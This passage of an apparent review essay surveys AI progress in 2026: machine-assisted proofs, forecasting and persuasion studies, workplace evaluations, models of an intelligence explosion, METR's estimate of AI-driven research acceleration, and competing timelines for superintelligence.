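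The other half is much harder, because it has to rule out every faster method, including those nobody has thought of. Before November, the best results of this kind showed only that the work must be at least a few times n², which left an exponent of 2 possible. OpenAI's 111-page proof starts by supposing that some method has an exponent below 9/4. It then uses that method to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem sets a minimum size for such networks, and the repeated shrinking would eventually produce one smaller than that, so the faster method can't exist. This is the sort of impossibility proof that van Rooij and colleagues wanted for machine learning.

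OpenAI also wrote the result in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Maier expects no effect on practical computing, because the theorem describes how the amount of computation grows for enormous grids, and ordinary grids are too small for it to matter.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the four-dimensional sphere

Prime numbers become rarer among larger numbers, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, puts a tight limit on the formula's error. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate can't be wrong by more than about 1.1 million.

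Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved it. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more Lean than people have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers the next day, and it passed.

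Nobody can read the proof in any ordinary sense. Alpöge tried to produce a prose version and gave up after more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore better evidence of what a mathematician and an AI can do together than of what the AI can do alone.

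Two weeks later, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two spaces are "topologically" the same if one can be stretched into the other without tearing or gluing. They are "smoothly" the same if this can be done without creating creases or corners, so that calculus works the same way on both. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space that is topologically a sphere is also smoothly a sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes six papers in which OpenAI claims that there are infinitely many exceptions. One exception is enough to disprove the conjecture, and Lean has accepted a proof that one exists.

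OpenAI's model found two routes to the result. One follows a research programme that Kim Morrison, a mathematician who now works on Lean, helped develop years earlier. Only the other has a Lean proof. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) is delighted and jokes that, without a Lean proof, the favoured first route may be "nonsense". Morrison has invited other mathematicians and their AIs to help write one.

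### How many problems AI has solved

Three famous results could be luck, so a count of solved problems is more informative. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mentioned them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 in the previous six months. That is more than they resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. The recent annual rate is sixteen times that of the best earlier year.

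Counting mentions can favour recent solutions, because papers stop describing a problem as open once somebody solves it. But only an enormous bias could produce a jump of this size. Another approach is to use lists that mathematicians drew up long before, such as David Hilbert's from 1900 or Ben Green's 100 open problems. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) did this in August, two months before OpenAI's largest release, and found that mathematics had probably sped up, though by an amount that was hard to measure.

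That release, on 6 October, contained results on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI considered 63% of them fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with complete Lean proofs. Of the results without them, OpenAI soon withdrew three and repaired 14. The computing time for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, less than a mathematician earns in a week.

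The figures don't support the suggestion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be a matter of searching through many cases. Counterexamples made up 21% of the October results, and among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that they were slightly less common in AI's results than in people's results from the past decade.

OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved only about 6% of them. That is extraordinary by human standards, since no mathematician has solved hundreds of major problems across the whole field. But anyone who brought the model a particular open problem should have expected it to fail. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton complained that OpenAI had not explained how it chose the problems or how often its model failed.

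### Solving problems and doing mathematics

Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and explain to one another why the answers are true. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) compared public accounts of AI's work on 11 problems with 58 papers by people who had worked on the same problems. The AI accounts concentrated on settling the problem and connecting ideas from different fields, while the human papers gave much more space to methods, the limits of the results and what to study next.

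This may reflect how companies announce results more than what their models can do. Still, it fits what some mathematicians saw in October. Roman Sauer recognised one of his own tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". He had borrowed the trick from one branch of mathematics to use in another. Wilton found that the write-ups varied wildly in quality and expected the checking to take months.

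The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he says he has no doubt that some would prove useful if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers. He adds that people could also leave the understanding to AI. Nobody has yet shown that AI can understand new ideas as well as it solves problems.

### A prediction about forecasting

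In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that is now the best-known alternative to predictions of superintelligence. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. Such technologies change the world over decades, as firms and institutions learn to use them, and people stay in control.

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make the unusually testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

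This rests on the view that human ability grows with people's tools. The brain has hardly changed since prehistoric times, but writing, science and computers let people do vastly more than their ancestors could. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think it misleading to compare AI with an unaided brain. They also think human limits are severe enough for a machine to leave people far behind in only a few real tasks, such as chess. In many others, features of the world, such as chance, limit how well anyone can do. Nobody, however clever, can predict a fair coin better than half the time, and if elections depend heavily on accidents that haven't happened yet, a good forecasting team may already be close to the best possible score.

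Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals were well ahead when the essay appeared, with a lead of about 20 points a question in spring 2025. By spring 2026 the lead had almost vanished. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that it was 0.26 points on questions from May to August, a statistical tie.

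On yes-or-no questions, Metaculus normally calculates such scores from the ratio of the probabilities the two sides gave to the actual outcome. A lead of 20 points corresponds to giving the right answer a 61% probability when the other side gives it 50%. A lead of 0.26 points, which is too small to matter, corresponds to 50.13% against 50%.

AI did better still in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, the first win for an AI, according to AFP and the Hindustan Times. The result is weaker evidence against the prediction than it looks, because luck affects who comes first in any one contest, and because the Cup ranks separate entrants, while Narayanan and Kapoor were mainly concerned with teams.

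So far the prediction has survived, but only narrowly. If skilled teams are already near the limit, bots should catch up but not pull ahead, which would explain two near-ties in a row. But a bot team that was still improving could also tie with the professionals for a season or two before overtaking them. The next few rounds should help to decide between these explanations, provided that the professionals don't start copying the bots. If they did, it would be more revealing to test whether people and bots together forecast better than bots alone, a comparison that Genewein and colleagues call human obsolescence.

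If AI and human forecasters stayed tied at predicting elections, AI could still become superintelligent as most people define it. Elections would be an exception like noughts and crosses, where a competent person can always force a draw. But a superintelligence that couldn't foresee political events much better than a good team of analysts could achieve less, because it would have a harder time outmanoeuvring governments.

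### Persuasion

Several experiments in 2025 compared how persuasive AI and people are. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues had people debate either another person or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 knew a few personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where there was a difference.

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to testing the prediction. People took a quiz and earned money for correct answers, while a persuader tried to talk them into a particular answer, sometimes a wrong one. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid extra for succeeding. When trying to mislead, Claude lowered people's accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and the human persuaders lowered it by about 8.

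The quiz-takers lost money, but they thought they were choosing the right answer. Tricking someone about a fact is easier than getting them to do something they know will hurt them. The human persuaders were also ordinary participants, not trained negotiators or salespeople. The experiment shows that an AI that is now well out of date could deceive people better than most amateurs can. That is worrying, but it doesn't show whether Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is right.

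The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured political opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 models about hundreds of issues. The models were most persuasive when their arguments contained many factual claims, and the techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a survey, so this study doesn't test the prediction either.

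Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified their general view. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with the AI 2027 team, whose scenario describes very rapid progress. Both sides agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They still disagreed about how likely that was.

### Easy questions and office work

The models that do so well in these fields still fail at things most people find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 questions that are easy for people but that some AI model had previously got wrong, and tested 18 models on them. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but averaged only 86% when a question counted only if the model got it right on every repeated attempt and every slightly altered version.

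Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual questions than with questions about text, which suggests that the models often misread the picture in the first place. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and don't show its worst performance. That worst performance matters a great deal in long tasks. A worker who gets each step right 97% of the time and can't correct mistakes will finish a 20-step job without an error only 54% of the time.

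Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that a model had got wrong, so the questions are unrepresentative. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks from Epoch's own work. Staff graded the output of six recent models by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

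In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This last fault could be serious if AI takes over more of AI research, because a system that can't recognise better work will have trouble improving on its own.

Epoch's trial covers one small organisation, whose staff set the standard and may have been hard to please. But Ding's comparison would also lead us to expect poor judgement about what matters. Good judgement is much harder to train than theorem-proving, where a computer can check every answer.

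### Which definitions today's systems meet

The best AI systems have reached narrow superhuman performance in solving open mathematical problems. Morris and colleagues would put that skill at their top level, alongside AlphaFold, because no individual can match it. Erler and Müller could call it a domain-specific superintelligence. The skill is much broader than chess, covering nearly every branch of mathematics, and it comes from general language models instead of programs built for one game.

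It even meets part of Genewein and colleagues' standard, because whole research fields had worked on the Riemann hypothesis and matrix multiplication for well over ten years without settling them. But the standard also requires reliability, and OpenAI's model failed on most of the problems it received.

No current system comes close to meeting Bostrom's definition or the one in the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. In forecasting, the best bots only tie with good human teams, and on Epoch's tasks the models did worse than employees. If a general intelligence must reach a minimum level in every area, today's models may not even qualify as AGI, because they have trouble with pictures.

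The comparison slightly understates what AI companies have. Unreleased models produced the most striking mathematical results, while Epoch tested publicly available ones. The unreleased models may also be better at office work, but we can't infer that from a proof about four-dimensional spheres.

The results matter most for Sanders and Casar's bill. A company could once have argued that its models fell short of the best specialists in every field. Mathematics is now an exception, so the company would have to argue about how many other fields the bill's "broad range" requires.

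## The intelligence explosion: whether AI research can speed itself up

AI does a growing share of the research that produces better AI. If it improved that research faster than the research got harder, progress would keep accelerating even without more people or computers. This acceleration is called the intelligence explosion, and it is the main reason some forecasters expect superintelligence within a few years.

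### Good's argument and its missing step

Good coined the term in 1965, and his argument takes up only a few sentences of his paper. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.

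Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The third step follows from the first two, because if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, that machine, as a better designer than any person, could presumably design a better one.

The fourth step is weaker because Good gave no reason why the improvements should stay large. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor designs one only 5% better, the next improvement is 2.5%, and so on. The machines would keep improving forever without getting more than about 21% better than the first. If every improvement were 10%, the fiftieth successor would be more than 100 times as good as the first machine.

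In *The Singularity*, Chalmers filled this gap with an extra premise, the proportionality thesis, which states that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He defended it by observing that even fairly small differences between human designers, such as the difference between Alan Turing and an average person, lead to large differences in what they design. That is true, but Turing worked when the field was new, so we can't infer from his success how much further a designer twice as good would get after others had found the easier ideas.

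The thesis also includes no timescale. If each generation of machines were 10% better than the last but took twice as long to design, machines would keep improving without an explosion.

### A simple model

A simple model gives an exact condition for an intelligence explosion. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a fixed set of computers. Assume that A is proportional to (cumulative research)^r, where cumulative research is all the research ever done on the software. Doubling cumulative research then doubles A if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2. Assume also that AI does all the research, at a rate proportional to A.

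With r = 1.2, A doubles when cumulative research grows by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78. Each doubling therefore requires 1.78 times as much research as the last. But the AI now works twice as fast, so the doubling takes 1.78 / 2 = 0.89 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes 12.

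| Doubling of A | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 16.2 | 12 | 10.7 |
| Third | 21.7 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Fourth | 29.3 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Fifth | 39.4 | 12 | 7.6 |
| All five | 119 | 60 | 48 |

When r is below 1, progress slows even though AI does all the work. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and with r = 1.2 infinitely many doublings would fit into about 110 months.

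Nothing real can double infinitely many times, so the model must fail before then. By the time a doubling took less than a month, the software would be about four million times as efficient as it was at the start, and it may well have reached a limit earlier.

The model also leaves out human researchers, new chips, the computers needed to test ideas, and the weeks or months it takes to train each new system. It treats r as constant, although r could fall as the best ideas run out. Finally, A measures efficiency, and software that does the same work on half the computers isn't necessarily more intelligent.

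### Estimates of r

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software. They got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, with wide margins of error. These figures are on opposite sides of the threshold, and neither covers the language models that companies now use in AI research.

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in 2025 that r for AI software is more likely than not to be above 1. In a later paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They concluded that once AI could do all AI research, there was about a 60% chance that it would make more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten years of progress in that time.

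The range is so wide partly because r is hard to measure. Measuring it requires counting all the research that went into a field, including failed and unpublished work. The field's researchers also got much more computing power for experiments over the same years, so it is hard to separate the effect of more thinking from the effect of more experiments.

This matters a great deal for an intelligence explosion because AI could increase the amount of thinking much faster than companies can build data centres. If thinking and experiments are equally important and the supply of chips stays fixed, doubling A makes research only about 1.41 times as fast. With r = 1.2, each doubling of A would then take 26% longer than the last, and progress would accelerate only if r exceeded 2.

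Supporters of the explosion argument reply that better software also makes experiments need less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. This works if researchers can use small experiments to predict how large systems will behave, but not if they have to test every idea at full size. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the question in 2025 with data from four AI companies. In one version of their analysis, researchers could largely replace computing power with thinking, but in another, which accounted for the growing size of the leading models, they couldn't.

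### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad gives the most systematic case against the explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He first argues that accelerating growth that lasts long enough to leave people far behind would be extraordinary, so the burden of proof is on its supporters, who need much better evidence than a short argument like Good's. This objection is fair, because Good's argument contains no evidence. Supporters answer that growth has accelerated before, in the world economy over most of recorded history. But economists disagree about how well the ancient data support this, and the acceleration stopped in the twentieth century.

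Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find. His best example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping up that pace in recent years took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that a company could have 18 times as many artificial researchers within hours by moving computers from other work. They also estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, after about 15 months, 18 times as many artificial researchers would use the same share of effective compute as the original number did at the start.

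The simple model already assumes that ideas get harder to find. Even with r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the last, but progress still accelerates because the researchers improve faster than the research gets harder. Thorstad's examples are therefore a reason to think r may be low, but they don't rule out an explosion.

His objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI did nine-tenths of a research project instantly but the remaining tenth took as long as before, the project would finish only ten times as fast. Narayanan, of *AI as Normal Technology*, thinks the outside world limits progress in much this way. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra illustrates this with self-driving cars, which have to drive in real traffic before their makers can learn from their failures. This affects driving much more than writing software,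 where AI can do most of the work inside a computer. But even there, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make new chips.

Thorstad also points to physical limits. Engineers can't shrink transistors below the size of atoms, and computers need electricity and cooling. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect growth to eventually flatten into an S-shaped curve. But growth could end far above the human level.

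Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess and weather forecasting, for instance, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement. But whether improvement is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Every 400 points added to a chess player's rating multiplies their odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. General intelligence has no agreed scale, so it's hard to tell which description would matter more.

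These objections are much stronger against an explosion that goes on for many years than against a short one. Suppose r is only 0.7, but handing research over to AI immediately makes it ten times faster. The first doubling then takes 1.2 months instead of 12. Each later doubling takes longer than the one before, but five still fit into the first year, which makes the software 32 times as efficient. Thorstad would be right that growth was slowing down, but the result might still be a superintelligence.

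### How much depends on software

The evidence suggests that software contributes a lot to AI's progress, so an explosion in software alone could matter. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers can reach the same performance with a sixth of the computation they needed a year earlier. Efficiency therefore doubles about every 4.6 months. If the first doubling took that long and r were 1.2, the simple model would reach its impossible infinity after about three and a half years instead of nine.

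Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in AI's abilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders have typically overestimated this number.

But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because a company can train its final model fairly cheaply after spending far more on the experiments that showed how to train it. His account therefore supports the idea that software drives progress, but it also gives a reason to doubt that thinking alone can improve the software.

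### Measuring the speed-up

Early evidence that AI speeds up programmers was weak. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, the results suggested a speed-up, but METR couldn't measure it reliably because many programmers didn't want to do some of their tasks without AI.

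The first trial is a good reason to distrust surveys. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a report on the risks of automated research. It objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own evidence that people judge such things badly.

METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing researchers and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On METR's main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was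 not the cause.

If these figures are right, AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall progress comes from better algorithms multiplied by more training compute, and researchers speed up only the algorithmic progress. For example, if compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, the combined growth is 24-fold. Doubling that pace means fitting two years' growth into one, which is 24 × 24, or 576-fold. If compute still grows only fourfold, algorithms have to improve 144-fold in that year, which would take about 2.8 years at the old pace.

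Improving algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers' thinking. If the two matter equally and only the thinking speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of the factor by which the algorithms improve. Cotra uses a factor of two to three for the algorithms, so the researchers would have to think four to nine times as fast. She raises this to perhaps ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

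Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure. But self-reports of this sort were very misleading in 2025, and Cotra's figure depends on several rough assumptions, so the agreement between them is only weak evidence.

The estimate of 1.9 is also sensitive to METR's choices. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the usual rate, and that the acceleration only becomes clear when the company's unreleased models are included.

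Outsiders also can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. That is unfortunate, because the two sides disagree most about bottlenecks.

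Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", set at roughly double the earlier pace. It told investors that it might reach this threshold soon, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company hasn't reached the point where AI improves itself without people, and that reaching it isn't inevitable.

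### Evidence from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI reported in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company also warned in *Research acceleration* (2026) that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as the amount of code and the number of experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

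A second OpenAI report, in November, showed that the intern's abilities are uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running a finished model).

The technology writer Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that the best-known forecasts are badly wrong. Many of them rely on METR's "time horizon", which measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they take people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extends METR's trend and gets a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models at an 80% success rate. He calculates that this is 133 times the horizon on real work inside OpenAI, which would be about 12 minutes. At Google, it would be about nine minutes.

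The comparison is a strong reason not to treat benchmark scores as a measure of how well AI does real jobs, but it is weaker evidence that AI isn't speeding up research. A researcher can run twenty agents at once and discard most of what they produce, so agents may save a lot of time even if they often fail. Some real tasks may also be impossible for anyone, which would lower the measured success rate. Naam's data also come from OpenAI and Google, while METR's estimate concerns Anthropic, which has published less.

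The time horizon has statistical problems too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. It found that raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart therefore doesn't represent a steady rise in the difficulty of the tasks AIs can do.

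METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. For one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of these tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though they kept improving quickly at work that a computer can check.

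This matters for an intelligence explosion because AI research includes both kinds of work. A computer can check whether a program runs faster, but choosing a research direction takes judgement, and researchers may not know for months whether they chose well.

### Seven bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could slow or stop progress from AGI to ASI, along with ways around them. They don't claim to know which will matter.

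| Bottleneck | Why it could slow progress | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good material for training | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Money and resources | Chips, energy and investment can't keep growing fast enough | Income from AI and more efficient methods |
| Today's basic design | Large neural networks may never reach AGI | Research into new designs |
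| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | Large numbers of artificial researchers |
| Abstraction | AI may only recombine human concepts | Learning directly from the physical world |
| Evaluation | Nobody can reliably score superhuman work | AI that helps to create and mark tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public anger lead to limits | Competition between companies and countries, which could weaken the limits |

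The abstraction problem is the most speculative. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on an enormous amount of text written before Isaac Newton. They doubt that it could work out general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. If they are right, today's models may depend on people for their deepest ideas. But Newton had only pre-Newtonian books, so the books alone can't be the obstacle. He could also observe the world, and an AI with instruments could do the same.

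Evaluation is a more immediate problem for an AI that improves itself. METR's result suggests that models can't yet design good tests without help, and in Epoch AI's trial they also judged their own work badly. Faster computers won't fix this, but AI researchers could still make rapid progress on skills with clear scores, such as programming, and much slower progress on the rest.

Genewein and colleagues also point out that AI can improve itself in ways other than rewriting its code. It can produce data that later models learn from, as AlphaZero did when it played against itself. Groups of AIs could also specialise, and use the time this saves to specialise further. These methods may get around some bottlenecks, but they all need computing power and a way to tell good results from bad ones.

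### When forecasters expect it

METR's estimate immediately affected the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. They added roughly 80% of the extra 0.9 to the original 1. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define its arrival as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

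Extending the recent trend in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how uncertainty was handled. Extending what staff say about their own speed-up gave mid-2028. The several methods used aren't fully independent, since most of them rely on data from Anthropic.

Sentinel has moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028.

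The Forecasting Research Institute got much later dates from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

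| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
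| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 |

These are different milestones, so more than one of the dates could be right. A machine could replace AI researchers in 2027 and still be unable to do the work of a good primary school teacher. "Every" occupation is also a stricter condition than "virtually all" tasks, because a single profession that is hard to automate could delay the date by decades.

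But the difference in milestones can't explain the whole gap. Outperforming top experts is harder than outperforming professionals at the 90th percentile, yet Lifland and colleagues expect it about twenty years before the panel expects the easier milestone. They think automated research would quickly produce AI that can do almost everything else. Most of the panel evidently didn't think so when the institute polled them in April and May, months before METR published its estimate.

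The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed quickly. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his expected date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence. Kokotajlo's version of the model then gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November.

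Changing a forecast after such a surprise is reasonable. But the largest reason for the change was METR's report, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's true acceleration were closer to 1.3 times than to two times. If so, the project would have to move many of its dates back again.

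## Overpopulation on Mars and the 2016 poll: the case that the debate is premature

Forecasts that superintelligence is only a few years away are recent. In the mid-2010s, most AI researchers thought it would take at least decades, and several of the best-known argued that it was too early to worry about its dangers. Their argument is easier to judge ten years later, and it could still be right if the current forecasts are wrong.

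### Mars, a dark room and warp drives

Andrew Ng co-founded the research team Google Brain and in 2015 was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said Mars might be overcrowded and polluted in a few hundred years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, if it ever did.

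Ng's reason was that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Translation programs had by then been trained on far more matching English and Chinese text than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that when Ng repeated the Mars comparison a year later, he also warned that robots would put people out of work.

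In a May 2016 essay for the magazine Aeon, Floridi compares the future of AI to a dark room, in which people can either panic about monsters or turn on the light to avoid bumping into the furniture. In a longer version published the year before, *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, Floridi objects to people who worry about superintelligence merely because it could happen. A man who already feels unwell could be ill tomorrow, and he could also be a butterfly dreaming that it is a man, but only the first possibility is a reason to do anything.

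Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whose company made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, called worrying about evil AI "an immense waste of time" in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He thought that, with spectacular luck, AI would have the intentions of a lizard within 30 years. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), he compared the worriers to people who see more efficient car engines and conclude that warp drives will soon follow.

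Brooks's explanation was that people confuse performance with competence. A person who can label a photograph "baby with a stuffed toy" also knows where the baby is in the picture and how to pick one up. A program of that time could produce the same label without knowing either, so its success was much weaker evidence of other abilities than a person's would have been.

### The argument in steps

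Ng, Floridi and Brooks stress different points, but together their remarks make one argument:

1. Superintelligence is a long way off.
2. Nobody knows what form it will take.
3. People who work on its dangers now will therefore probably waste their effort.
4. They can safely wait, because there will be enough time once the form is clear.

The first premise requires confidence that superintelligence is distant, and not knowing when it will arrive doesn't justify that confidence. Brooks cites a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found that experts did no better than anyone else and tended to predict it was 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were writing. He concludes that nobody knows when it will arrive, which means he doesn't know that it will take centuries.

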